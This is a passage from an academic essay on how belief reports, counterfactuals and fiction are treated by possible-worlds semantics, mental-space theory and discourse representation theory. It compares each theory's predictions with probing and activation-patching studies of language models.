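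The actual world is missing from Ann's set because she is wrong about the key. "Know" is factive, so its set must always include the world of evaluation. Whatever is true throughout the set is then true in that world too. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, also use a set of worlds for "want", namely those in which all of a person's desires are fulfilled.

Beliefs about beliefs, which were awkward for Frege, cause no trouble here. To evaluate "Ben thinks that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer", we go from w₁ to each world that fits Ben's beliefs. From each such world, we then go to the worlds that fit what Ann believes in that world.

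The index also separates de re from de dicto readings. In an exercise by Potts, only one dress is inexpensive in the actual world. A shopper buys that dress in both worlds where she gets everything she wants, but in one of them it isn't inexpensive. "She wants to buy an inexpensive dress" is true if we evaluate "inexpensive" in the actual world (de re) and false if we evaluate it in the worlds of her desires (de dicto).

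Names are harder for this view to handle. Many philosophers follow Kripke in holding that a proper name picks out the same thing at every world where that thing exists. "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are then true at the same worlds, so Hintikka's clause implies that Lois believes both, as Salmon holds. Hintikka let a name pick out different people at different belief worlds. On his account, "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name two different men at the worlds that fit Lois's beliefs.

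### Counterfactuals and stories

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used possible worlds to explain counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened. In the simplified version of their account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009), "If A were the case, B would be" is true if and only if B is true at the closest worlds where A is true, meaning those most like the actual world. "If Ann had looked in the safe, she would have found the key" is true because in the closest worlds where she looks, the key is still in the safe.

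Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Suppose that, if the key weren't in the safe, it could just as easily have been in the drawer or the cupboard. Lewis then counts "If it weren't in the safe, it would be in the drawer" as false. Stalnaker could say that the facts don't settle whether it is true.

Actual facts carry over into a counterfactual unless its supposition changes them, but they carry over into a belief report only if the believer accepts them. Ann herself thinks that if she looked in the safe, she would not find the key. A network that shifted the index in the same way for every operator would get either counterfactuals or belief reports wrong.

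In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), Lewis proposed, roughly, that something is true in a story if it is true at the worlds closest to ours where somebody tells the story as known fact. For example, Conan Doyle never compares the distances from Sherlock Holmes's home to Paddington and Waterloo stations. But Holmes lives in Baker Street, which in the real London is nearer to Paddington, so it is true in the stories that he lives nearer to Paddington. Lewis also considered measuring closeness from the world as people generally believed it to be when the author wrote, since those beliefs may have been wrong.

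Inconsistent stories are a problem for this account. Arthur Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one book and in his leg in another, so no possible world fits both descriptions. One can divide the stories into consistent parts and use a separate set of worlds for each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't work for deliberate contradictions. If a mathematician in a novel makes a round square and her colleagues are amazed, cutting out the contradiction leaves their amazement unexplained.

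### Lewis on the word "actual"

In our table, w₁ is labeled "actual". Lewis argued in "Anselm and Actuality" (1970) that this label shows only which world we are in. He took "actual" to be an indexical, a word like "here" or "now" whose reference depends on the context in which it is used. When we talk about the actual world, we refer to ours. A person at w₃ who used the same phrase would refer to w₃ and would be just as right, so nothing within a world marks it as the actual one.

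Lewis supported this with an argument about knowledge. If actuality were a special property that only one world has, people at other worlds would have the same kind of evidence that their world had it, so we couldn't know that ours did. Critics answer that merely possible people don't exist and so have no evidence about anything. Lewis couldn't accept this answer, because he believed that other worlds are as real as ours. Few philosophers agree with him about that, but the indexical analysis of "actual" doesn't depend on it. Stalnaker accepted the analysis but held that other worlds are only ways things might have been.

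The sentence "The key is in the safe" in Ann's text could come from a police report or the first page of a novel. The wording would be the same in both, so a reader who takes it as fact does so because of the surrounding context.

### The problem of logical omniscience

The linguists Tancredi and Sharvit restate Hintikka's clause in terms of entailment, so that a believes p if a's beliefs, taken together, entail p. The main objection to the clause is that people don't believe everything their beliefs entail.

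Suppose Ann has counted the keys in a box and believes there are 91. Since 91 = 7 × 13, every world where the box has 91 keys is a world where it has 7 × 13 keys. By Hintikka's clause, Ann believes the number is 7 × 13, even if she thinks 91 is prime or has never tried to factor it.

*Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions* (Speaks 2007) shows how general the problem is. If Q is a necessary consequence of P, then P is true at exactly the same worlds as "P and Q", so the two are the same proposition. Anyone who believes P therefore believes "P and Q". If believing a conjunction means believing both of its parts, that person also believes Q.

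Necessary truths make the problem worse, because they are all true at every world. Fermat's last theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. On this account it is the same proposition as 2 + 2 = 4, so mathematicians believed it throughout the centuries they spent trying to prove it. Contradictory beliefs are also a problem. If no world fits what Ann believes, her set of worlds is empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so she counts as believing every proposition.

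Philosophers call a context hyperintensional if swapping necessarily equivalent clauses in it can change whether the whole sentence is true (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021). Belief reports seem to be hyperintensional, but sets of possible worlds can't distinguish necessarily equivalent clauses.

One reply is to add impossible worlds. Ann's beliefs could then fit a world with 91 keys where 91 is prime. In Veikko Rantala's 1982 version, an impossible world assigns truth values to sentences arbitrarily, so no belief has to follow from any other. But if the worlds have no logical structure, we might as well describe Ann's beliefs with a list of sentences. If we require the worlds to obey a weaker logic, Ann believes everything that follows by that logic, which is a smaller version of the same problem. On a more recent account by Jens Christian Bjerring and Mattias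 Skipper, if a conclusion follows from what Ann knows in n steps, she can come to know it after n steps of reasoning, but she doesn't have to know it yet.

Other theories make contents finer than sets of possible worlds, and Muskens describes several of them in *Intensional Models for the Theory of Types*. Lewis built the meaning of a sentence as a tree that keeps the meanings of its parts, so "91" and "7 × 13" contribute different branches. Yiannis Moschovakis treated a sense as an algorithm and the reference as the value it returns. Muskens notes that in these proposals an expression determines an intension and the intension determines an extension, although the proposals differ on what an intension is.

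Lewis and Stalnaker also suggested that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. Lewis, for example, once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No world fits all three beliefs, but he used different ones on different occasions. Each fragment has its own set of worlds, and a person need not draw conclusions that require combining fragments.

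Fragments explain Lewis's mistake better than Ann's. "There are 91 keys" entails "there are 7 × 13 keys" without help from any other belief, so a fragment that contains one contains the other. Stalnaker's answer was that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about language, so Ann doesn't know that "91 = 7 × 13" expresses a truth. This saves the theory, but when Ann does the division, she seems to learn something about a number rather than about language.

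### What the view predicts about a network

Hintikka's clause separates the content of a belief from the worlds where we evaluate it. Given the bridging assumption, a competent network should separate them too. Its code for "the key is in the drawer" should stay the same whether the clause stands alone, follows "Ann thinks" or appears in a novel, while a separate code for the index changes. Quigley's vector logic shows how this could work. A world is a vector w, the content of a sentence is a matrix P, and the product Pw gives the sentence's truth value at that world. Changing the index replaces w and leaves P alone. Altering only a network's index should therefore change whose version of events appears in its output, without changing what either version contains.

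A network that follows Hintikka's clause should also treat necessarily equivalent contents alike. If it accepts that Ann believes there are 91 keys, it should accept that she believes there are 7 × 13. Saba counts it as a mistake when a model replaces 16 with √256 in a report, but the clause allows that inference. If a model rejected the inference, as most people would, that would be evidence against treating contents as sets of possible worlds, but not against a shifting index, which can also be combined with impossible worlds or finer-grained contents.

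If "actual" is an indexical, reality should be one more setting of the index, and the network should process "in fact" the same way as "Ann thinks" or "in the novel", with no special signal for actual content. This prediction follows less strictly than the others because Lewis was analyzing a word. A network might still mark its own world because the marker is useful, just as a park map marks where the visitor is standing.

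### Directions for possible and impossible events

Some of the evidence concerns a simpler ability, recognizing which events could happen. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied four categories of events in eleven models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with "yesterday" inconceivable.

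For each pair of categories, they gave a model matched sentences such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" (impossible) and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh" (inconceivable). They averaged the differences between the activations at the sentences' final periods to get a modal difference vector, much as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along this vector.

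Researchers had previously relied on the probability that a model assigns to a sentence, which is a poor guide. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested sentences in which plausibility conflicted with how closely the words were related. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is impossible, but "microscope" fits the topic better than "traveler" does. Related words also caused systematic errors in the probability measure in Lepori and colleagues' tests, but the vectors handled such cases reliably. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories in the new datasets, which included other kinds of impossibility, such as a person being born with wings. Results for smaller models were mixed.

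The vectors also matched people's judgments. Only 5% of participants thought that someone could clean a cloud. The prediction based on Gemma-2-9B's vectors was 9%, while the one based on sentence probability was 57%. There is preliminary evidence that the vectors also affect what models write. With the vector for impossibility added, Gemma-2-2B continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "telescope" instead of "tape measure". But the steering often failed. For example, with the vector for inconceivability added, Llama-3.2-3B still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat.

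These results show that models classify events relative to our world. Lepori and colleagues define an impossible event as one that breaks the laws of nature in "our world", and they note that it might happen in a world with other laws, but they didn't vary the world in their tests. To test for a shift of index, one could tell the model that fire freezes whatever it touches, and then check whether chilling a drink with fire moves toward the possible end while the code for the event itself stays the same. Their directions also wouldn't help with Ann's key, because a key in a drawer and a key in a safe are equally ordinary, and the model has to work out which of these two possible states holds, and for whom.

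In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied logical impossibility in Gemma 3 4B using 85 statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Probes separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with at most 0.52 for classifiers that saw only words or letter sequences. But all the coherent statements were controls that Lee wrote to accompany the puzzles, so the probes may have detected the difference between controls and puzzles. Lee left worlds whose rules are stated in the prompt for future work.

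### Experiments that change the context

In *Unpredictable But Expected*, Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) varied the context by comparing passages in which Mary tells a friend what she "did" with passages about what she "dreamt". Across nine models, "dreamt" generally made odd events more expected, but the ordinary event remained far more expected in every model. This may be reasonable, because a dream can contain countless odd events and no single one has to be more likely than the ordinary one. The experiment measured only word probabilities, so it can't show whether an index shifted or the model became less certain.

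*Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tests whether models can follow explicit rules about worlds, using logic problems that share the same formulas but differ in which worlds are accessible from which, or in what exists at each. For example, "necessarily p" implies p if every world is accessible from itself, but not otherwise. "Know" differs from "believe" in the same way, since only knowing p implies p. When they had to answer directly, four of five recent models did worse than a baseline given only the condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% this way, but 88.1% on the same prompts when it could reason first. So at least one model can apply stated rules about worlds if it works through the problem in writing. The result doesn't show that it represents an index when it reads an ordinary story.

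Steele, Wen and Han tested this more directly in two papers from July 2026. They gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" and asked either what color Anna believes the cup is or what color it actually is. They used distributed alignment search, a refined form of activation patching, which learns a small set of directions and replaces only the part of an activation that lies along them.

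*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) first intervenes at the color word. In models from three families, directions trained to change the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, 87% to 95% as strongly. The models therefore seem to store "blue" in much the same way whether it is Anna's belief or a fact.

They then replaced activations at the end of the question with activations from a text about a different object in a different color. If the patch carried a color, the model should have named the color from that other text, but it never did. Patches from belief texts always made the model give the color Anna believed the cup to be, and patches from reality texts always made it give the real color. Removing the belief directions from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero. These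 results fit the predicted separation of content from index well. However, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly distinguished believed colors from real ones using the activation at the color word. The color word therefore does carry information about its context, but the directions that control the color don't depend on that information.

The other paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tested whether the same index serves other contexts. The researchers trained directions on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, and applied them to others, including beliefs and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, the average was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. They had set the threshold for a shared mechanism at 0.7 in advance, and some runs on Qwen and Falcon fell below it.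 They take the result as support for Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces, but possible-worlds semantics would also suggest a single index for every operator.

"Might" was an exception. When a text said that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, models asked about the possible belief put 40% to 96% of the probability on red. Steele and colleagues conclude that the models conflate the possible with the actual. That may be too harsh, because whatever is actual is also possible, so "red" is a true answer even if it isn't the one the researchers wanted.

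The evidence on whether reality has a special mark is mixed. At the question, models represented belief and reality along nearly perpendicular directions, which doesn't look like a single variable with two values. But Steele and colleagues found an equally sharp separation between "believes" and "used to believe", so reality isn't unusual in this way. Reality does seem to be the default, since models gave the real color 75% to 100% of the time when the question named no perspective. Lewis could accept this, because a sentence without an operator takes its index from the context. Because the texts marked reality with the words "in reality" and the colors were arbitrary, the experiments show how models find the real color within a text, but not whether a model distinguishes that text's reality from what it represents as the actual world.

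Other findings count against a fixed code for content. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), researchers replaced the name of a medical treatment with "toaster" in accounts of clinical evidence. After about six mentions, a probe on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct classified "toaster" as a treatment. It did not do so after unrelated medical text of similar length. If only the index had shifted, "toaster" should still have meant a kitchen appliance, in a world where such appliances cure people. The model may instead have inferred that the word named a drug. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a direction for truth flipped when the prompt declared an "opposite day".

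Even the strongest of these results, those on beliefs and reality, can be explained without sets of worlds. A network could answer every question about the cup by attaching the label "Anna" to "blue" and looking it up. The two accounts differ when a belief leaves several possibilities open. If Ann thinks the key is in the drawer or the cupboard but doesn't know which, there is no single location to look up. On Hintikka's account, her set contains worlds where the key is in the drawer and worlds where it is in the cupboard, so she believes that it is in one of the two but doesn't believe that it is in the drawer. Quigley's proof shows that the belief operator also stops being linear in this case. Steele and colleagues gave each character one definite color for each object, so their experiments didn't test it.

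## The third view: discourse is sorted into linked mental spaces

On the third view, people following a story do something close to attaching the label "Anna" to "blue" and looking it up later. They open a small file for what Anna thinks, write "the cup is blue" in it, and keep it separate from the file for what is actually true. They don't consider every way the world could be. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier developed this view in the 1980s and called the files mental spaces. In *Mental Spaces*, he describes them as "very partial assemblies" that we construct as we think and talk.

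### How a text opens and fills spaces

A mental space contains elements, which stand for people and things, and their properties and relations. A discourse starts from a base space, which is usually the speaker's reality. Expressions that Fauconnier calls space builders then open further spaces or return to earlier ones. Space builders include phrases such as "in 1966", adverbs such as "possibly", connectives such as "if … then", and subject-verb combinations such as "Fred believes" (Evans and Green, 2006, *Meaning construction and mental spaces*).

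Ann's text takes three steps:

1. The base space B has elements for Ann (a) and the key (k). "Ann thinks" opens a belief space M under B, with counterparts a′ and k′.
2. "The key is in the drawer" adds the relation IN k′ d′ to M, where d′ is the drawer.
3. "The key is in the safe" has no space builder, so it adds IN k s to B, where s is the safe.

The two locations don't conflict because they are in different spaces. A connector links k to k′, so the reader still knows that both sentences are about the same key.

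A short text can need many spaces. In one of Fauconnier's examples, Achilles chases a tortoise that he wrongly thinks is slow, and the narrator goes on to wonder about the animal:

| Space | What opens it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Base | the start of the text | Achilles chases a tortoise, which is fast |
| Belief, under the base | "He thinks" | the tortoise is slow |
| Future, under the belief | "he will" | Achilles catches the tortoise |
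| Counterfactual, under the base | "If" with "had been" | the tortoise is slow and Achilles catches it |
| Possibility, under the base | "Maybe" | the tortoise is really a hare |

The counterfactual space repeats what Achilles believes and expects, but it belongs to the narrator, who knows that the tortoise is fast. A reader therefore has to remember both the content and the space it belongs to.

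Unlike a possible world, which settles every question, a mental space contains only what the text and the reader's background knowledge have put there. Ann's belief space can therefore include the claim that there are 91 keys without the claim that there are 7 × 13 keys. *Mental Spaces* (Nolan, 2001), a summary of Fauconnier's book, points out that spaces need not be consistent either. A space for the Sherlock Holmes stories can put Watson's wound in both his shoulder and his leg. Partial spaces avoid the problem of logical omniscience but leave simple inferences unexplained. If Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and the drawer is in the kitchen, we expect her to think the key is in the kitchen, but a partial space doesn't guarantee that she will.

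### The girl with blue eyes

Fauconnier (1985), in *Flowing of background information*, introduced mental spaces with a sentence that seems to contradict itself: "The girl with blue eyes has green eyes." It makes sense if we are discussing a painting in which the artist gave a blue-eyed model green eyes.

Fauconnier explains such sentences with the access principle. If a connector F links an element a to a counterpart b, so that b = F(a), we can pick out b by naming or describing a. "In the painting, the girl with blue eyes has green eyes" then works as follows:

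1. The base space contains a girl x, who has blue eyes.
2. "In the painting" opens a space P with a painted girl x′, where x′ = F(x).
3. "The girl with blue eyes" describes x, and the access principle lets it pick out x′.
4. "Has green eyes" adds green eyes to x′ in P.

Neither girl has eyes of two colors. The sentence also has a contradictory reading, in which "the girl with blue eyes" describes the painted girl directly, so she has both blue and green eyes in the painting. The connector also works in the other direction, so someone looking at the painting could say, "In reality, the girl with green eyes has blue eyes."

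The de re reading of a belief report works like the painting example, with a belief in place of the painting. In another of Fauconnier's examples, Ursula meets James Bond, the top British spy, who is posing as Earl Grey, a wealthy tea importer. She finds him handsome. "Ursula thinks the top British spy is handsome" is true de re because the description fits Bond in the base space and the connector leads from him to his counterpart in Ursula's belief space. "Ursula thinks the wealthy tea importer is handsome" is true de dicto because the description fits that counterpart within her belief space. The de re reading of "Ann thinks the key to the safe is in the drawer" works like the sentence about the spy.

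Fauconnier concludes that opacity can occur wherever two spaces are linked, including spaces for times, and that it has little to do with belief in particular. Nolan's example is "In 1929, the lady with white hair was blond." The description fits the woman now, and the connector links her to her younger self in 1929.

An element can also have more than one counterpart in another space. Lois Lane's belief space contains two men who are both counterparts of one man in the base space. If we evaluate "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" by starting from the man in the base, we can reach the counterpart who flies, and the report is true, as Salmon holds. If we look for the man called Clark Kent in Lois's own space, the report is false, as Frege holds. The theory allows both readings and doesn't make either the literal one. Fauconnier denies that a sentence has a fixed number of readings. He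 argues that "If I were your father, I would help you" has at least three, but that it has nine if Kirk Douglas says it to Jane Fonda while they are making a film.

### What passes between a space and its parent

A text never lists everything a character believes, so readers fill in the rest. On Fauconnier's account, a new space inherits its parent's content by default, except where this would contradict what the text explicitly puts in the new space. Suppose we are discussing Romeo's hostility toward Juliet, and someone says, "Maybe Romeo is in love with Juliet." The new space inherits their names and much else about them, but not his dislike of her.

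This rule carries too much information into belief spaces. Suppose Ann puts the key in the drawer and leaves, and Ben then moves it to the safe. If the reader now opens a space for Ann's beliefs, the rule predicts that it will inherit the key's new location, since no sentence has explicitly contradicted it. To represent Ann's belief correctly, the reader has to use background knowledge about what people can see. Fauconnier's theory allows for such knowledge but has no precise rule for applying it.

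Presuppositions usually pass in the other direction, from an embedded space up toward the base. A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, such as the content of the clause after a factive verb like "know", and it normally survives when the sentence is negated. In the interview *Semantics and Cognition*, Fauconnier, Almeida and Lisboa Júnior (2020) discuss how presuppositions "float" upward until they meet a contradiction or a version of themselves that the text has already stated or implied.

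Fauconnier's example is "Luke believes that Mary wants the king of France to visit," which presupposes that France has a king. By default, the presupposition passes from Mary's wishes to Luke's beliefs and then to the base, so a king exists in all three spaces. If the text has established that France has no king, the presupposition goes no higher than Luke's beliefs. If it has established that Luke doesn't think there is one, the king exists only in the space of Mary's wishes. In "If John has children, we know that he is a father," the main clause presupposes that John is a father, but the if-clause already implies this. The presupposition therefore stops there, and the sentence leaves open whether John has children.

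A presupposition can also come from the parent space. Suppose Luke smokes heavily, but a portrait shows him with rosy cheeks and no cigarette. A friend can say that in the picture Luke has stopped smoking. "Stopped" presupposes that he used to smoke, which is true of the real Luke but need not be part of the picture.

Some of the content in an embedded clause should reach the base. From "Ann thinks the key to the safe is in the drawer", a reader normally concludes that the safe has a key, even though "the key to the safe" follows "thinks". But if the reader has already learned from the text that the safe opens only with a code, the key exists only in Ann's belief space. A network that kept all embedded content out of the base would therefore make mistakes too.

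### File cards and boxes

Two formal theories from the early 1980s use similar ideas. The linguist Irene Heim compared following a discourse to keeping file cards. An indefinite phrase such as "a key" normally starts a new card, while "the key" or "it" adds information to an existing one. Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, traces the comparison to Lauri Karttunen's 1976 work and, further back, to the cards on which historians record their findings on each topic.

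Hans Kamp developed discourse representation theory independently. Its basic unit is a box with a list of discourse referents, which stand for the things under discussion, and a list of conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) illustrates it with "A farmer chased a donkey":

[x, y: farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)]

If the next sentence is "He caught it", the reader adds referents v and w and the condition caught(v, w). The reader then resolves the pronouns by adding v = x and w = y, which means the farmer caught the donkey.

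Boxes can contain other boxes. "Pedro doesn't have a donkey" has the form

[x: Pedro(x), ¬[y: donkey(y), owns(x, y)]]

The inner box can use x, but the outer box can't use y. This explains why "It is grey" makes no sense as the next sentence if "it" is supposed to be the donkey. If we treat "thinks" in a similar way, Ann's text becomes

[a, k, s: Ann(a), key(k), safe(s), in(k, s), thinks(a, [d: drawer(d), in(k, d)])]

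The inner box is Ann's sub-file. The outer box introduces k, so this version gives the de re reading, in which Ann has a belief about a particular key. If Ann wrongly thinks she owns a spare key, the referent for that key should go in the inner box, since no such key exists outside her beliefs.

Zeevat proposes instead that each believer has a separate set of cards, and that cards in different sets can share some of their information. This makes sense of Kripke's Paderewski case, in which someone takes the pianist and the statesman for different people. The speaker has one card for Paderewski and that person has two, each sharing some information with the speaker's. *File Change Semantics for Preschoolers* (2007) applies Heim's theory to child development. It tries to explain why children begin to understand false beliefs at around four, about the same age as they begin to understand that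 one thing can have two names.

### The objection about truth conditions

Kamp's boxes have exact truth conditions. The box for the farmer and the donkey is true if some function f maps x and y to individuals such that f(x) is a farmer, f(y) is a donkey, and f(x) chased f(y). The box about Pedro is true if some function f maps x to someone called Pedro and cannot be extended to a donkey that he owns.

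Fauconnier's theory describes how a hearer adds IN k′ d′ to a space for Ann's beliefs, but it has no comparable definition of what must be true of Ann for the report to be correct. Nolan acknowledges that the theory also has no complete procedure for deriving the spaces from a text, because context and culture help create them. This makes the theory hard to refute, because one can usually add another space or connector to explain an unexpected reading. *Understanding Counterfactuality*, a review of psychological experiments on how people understand counterfactuals, likewise finds no clear predictions in the theory about whether opening a space takes mental effort or how long people maintain one.

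Cognitive linguists reply that the objection is wrong to start from truth conditions. In the interview, Fauconnier argues that a sentence gives the hearer instructions for building meaning in context, and that truth conditions, if there are any, come at the end of this process. He once heard a tennis commentator announce that Martina Navratilova was "three points away from the airport". We have to work out that losing three more points would put her out of the tournament and send her home before we can check whether the sentence is true.

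The reply is persuasive about where truth conditions come from but doesn't explain what they are. A theory of belief reports should explain when a report is true, even if truth conditions come last. Evans and Green also argue that ambiguity creates a contradiction for truth-conditional theories, since an ambiguous sentence could be both true and false in the same situation. That argument is weak, because a truth-conditional theory can assign separate truth conditions to each reading.

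However, Kamp's theory still needs a rule for "thinks" to give belief reports exact truth conditions. If we borrow Hintikka's rule, the problem of logical omniscience returns.

For the study of neural networks, the lack of truth conditions matters less. Fauconnier and Kamp both describe representations that a hearer builds, so their theories already concern what Marr called the algorithmic level. The bridging assumption therefore only has to extend an account of human hearers to networks, rather than turn a definition of truth into a claim about processing. The vagueness of mental spaces is a bigger problem here, because the theory can accommodate almost any reading of a sentence and therefore almost any activation.

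### What the view predicts about a network

If a competent network sorts content into spaces, it should store what Ann believes about the key separately from where the key is, so that changing one leaves the other unchanged. The possible-worlds view instead predicts one code for the content and a separate code for the index. In Steele and colleagues' experiments with colored cups, the directions that controlled a color at the color word worked for both belief and reality, which counts against a simple version of separate storage. But a network could store the color in a shared format and still keep a separate record of which color belongs to which space. Steele and colleagues also found that one mechanism largely serves beliefs, hypotheticals and the past, which supports Fauconnier's claim that these contexts work alike.

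The network should also link counterparts. If it reads that Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and then that the key is made of brass, it should be able to answer de re questions about where Ann thinks the brass key is. Disrupting the link should impair these answers without changing what the network has stored about the actual key and about Ann's beliefs.

The view also predicts that the base has a special role. Sentences without a space builder should add to it by default, other spaces should inherit from it, and presuppositions should reach it unless something blocks them. On Lewis's view of "actual", by contrast, reality needs no such privilege. As Nolan stresses, though, the base is the speaker's representation of reality, which may be wrong. A network could correctly track the base of a newspaper article without accepting any of the article's claims, so finding the base would not be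 enough to show what the network itself takes to be true.

The most distinctive prediction is about errors. If spaces inherit by default, mistakes should often consist of content leaking between a space and its parent. The key's actual location could leak down into Ann's beliefs, or Ann's belief could leak up and be treated as fact. Both errors should be less common when the text states the conflict outright, as in "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer, but it is in the safe," than when the reader has to infer it from what Ann saw. Presupposed content should also leak upward more often than the main claim of an embedded clause. Random errors should show neither pattern.

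The theory also suggests how a network might handle undecided beliefs, which the cup experiments didn't test. "Either … or" is a space builder, so if Ann thinks the key is in the drawer or the cupboard, her belief space could have two smaller spaces under it, one for each location. The network would have to combine them to answer a question about what she believes, but it wouldn't need to represent a set of complete worlds.

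### Reading the file cards of BART and T5

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models track the things in a text as they change. Chalmers used this study as an example of reading propositions from a network. The study used BART and T5, which both have an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes a continuation. Unlike the text generators described earlier, the encoder can use later words when it computes the activation at an earlier one, so the vector for the first mention of a chest can reflect what happens to the chest afterward.

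The researchers used two kinds of text. Alchemy contains human-written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing colored liquids in beakers, and the researchers added a description of each beaker's starting contents. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. If a chest contains only a key and the player picks up the key, the chest is now empty, although the text doesn't state this. The researchers first trained the models further to predict the next instruction or the next part of the game.

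Li and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained probes on it. To test the proposition that the chest was open, for example, they wrote it as a short sentence, ran the sentence through the same encoder, and averaged the resulting vectors. They also averaged the vectors at the story's mentions of the chest. In TextWorld, a simple classifier combined the two averages and labeled the proposition true, false or unknown. In Alchemy, where the text always determines what each beaker contains, the probe chose the description that best matched the beaker's vector.

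The table shows how often the probes got everything right about an entity (or, in TextWorld, a pair of entities), and how often they did so for the whole situation. The last two rows are guesses that use no network.

| Source of the answer | Alchemy, entity | Alchemy, whole | TextWorld, entity | TextWorld, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
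| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The models carried information about changes that the text only implied. Most of it came from their general training, since T5 without the extra training still scored 74.1% on entities in Alchemy and 94.3% in TextWorld. But the lead over the baselines in Alchemy was only about ten percentage points, and even the best probe recovered the whole situation in barely half of the TextWorld cases. *Implicit Representations* says most people would find these tasks very simple.

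Heim's comparison suggests that information about a thing should be on that thing's card. In Alchemy it largely was. A probe that had to predict a beaker's contents from the words describing a different beaker did barely better than guessing the most common final state. In TextWorld, however, predicting an object's state from mentions of another object reduced accuracy on entities by only 2.4 percentage points for BART and 1.4 for T5. The information there was spread across the text, so the idea of one card for each object fits much less well.

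The intervention provides the best evidence that the models use this information. Li and colleagues wrote two texts with the same starting description. In the first text, the first beaker is then drained, and in the second text, the second beaker is. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. If each set of vectors works like a card that records a beaker's state, the decoder should treat both beakers as empty, although neither text describes that situation.

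They then had the decoder write instructions and counted how many would make sense if both beakers were empty. For T5, 75.4% did after the replacement, compared with 37.9% for the first text and 29.1% for the second. For BART, the figures were 57.7%, 20.4% and 16.1%. The models often behaved as if the replacement had changed their record of one beaker, though a substantial share of the instructions still used a beaker that should have been empty. The researchers had trained the models on artificially generated instructions like those used in this experiment.

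Li and colleagues compare what they found to "the simplest components" of discourse representation theory, which is fair because their probes and interventions tested file cards but not sub-files. Each text describes a single situation, and the probe never has to recover a character's mistaken belief. Even the label "unknown" in TextWorld marks what the text leaves open rather than what a character believes.

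A small change to the intervention would test whether the models keep sub-files. The second text could end with "Ann thinks someone has drained the second beaker" while the beaker is full. If the models keep a sub-file for Ann, transferring the vectors for that beaker should change their answers about her belief, but they should still produce continuations in which someone pours from it. Later work on entity tracking and on binding IDs, the vectors that tie an entity to its attributes, makes it possible to look for this separation more directly.

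## The fourth view: models track what a text supports, not what is actual

In Ann's text, "The key is in the safe" counts as actual content because the narrator asserts it. A language model can't look in the safe, and in the main phase of its training it only has to predict the next token. To do that, it has to represent both what Ann thinks and what the narrator claims, since both affect how the text continues. On the fourth view, the model tracks what a text or a speaker treats as true, and training doesn't require it to keep a separate record of what is actual.

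The first three views predict nothing about a network without the bridging assumption. The fourth view starts from training instead, and assumes that training gives a network only what it needs to predict text.

### Models as players of characters

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an encyclopedia whose authors disagree. A third of them believe one set of propositions, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels. Partway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the articles' content matched that type's beliefs.

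When the first type accepts a proposition and the second rejects it, this network gives the proposition a high probability in one article and a low one in the next. There is therefore no good answer to whether the network believes it. Andreas says the same of language models trained on the writing of people who disagree. In these models, beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context", and we shouldn't expect the model as a whole to have any.

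Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots in similar terms. The prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would. They think there is no true voice behind the characters, and that the model doesn't settle on one character. They compare this to a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it had not chosen one beforehand. Similarly, if a story says only that Ann has lost her key, a model may put the key in the drawer in one continuation and in the safe in another. On this view, there is no further fact about where the model takes the key to be.

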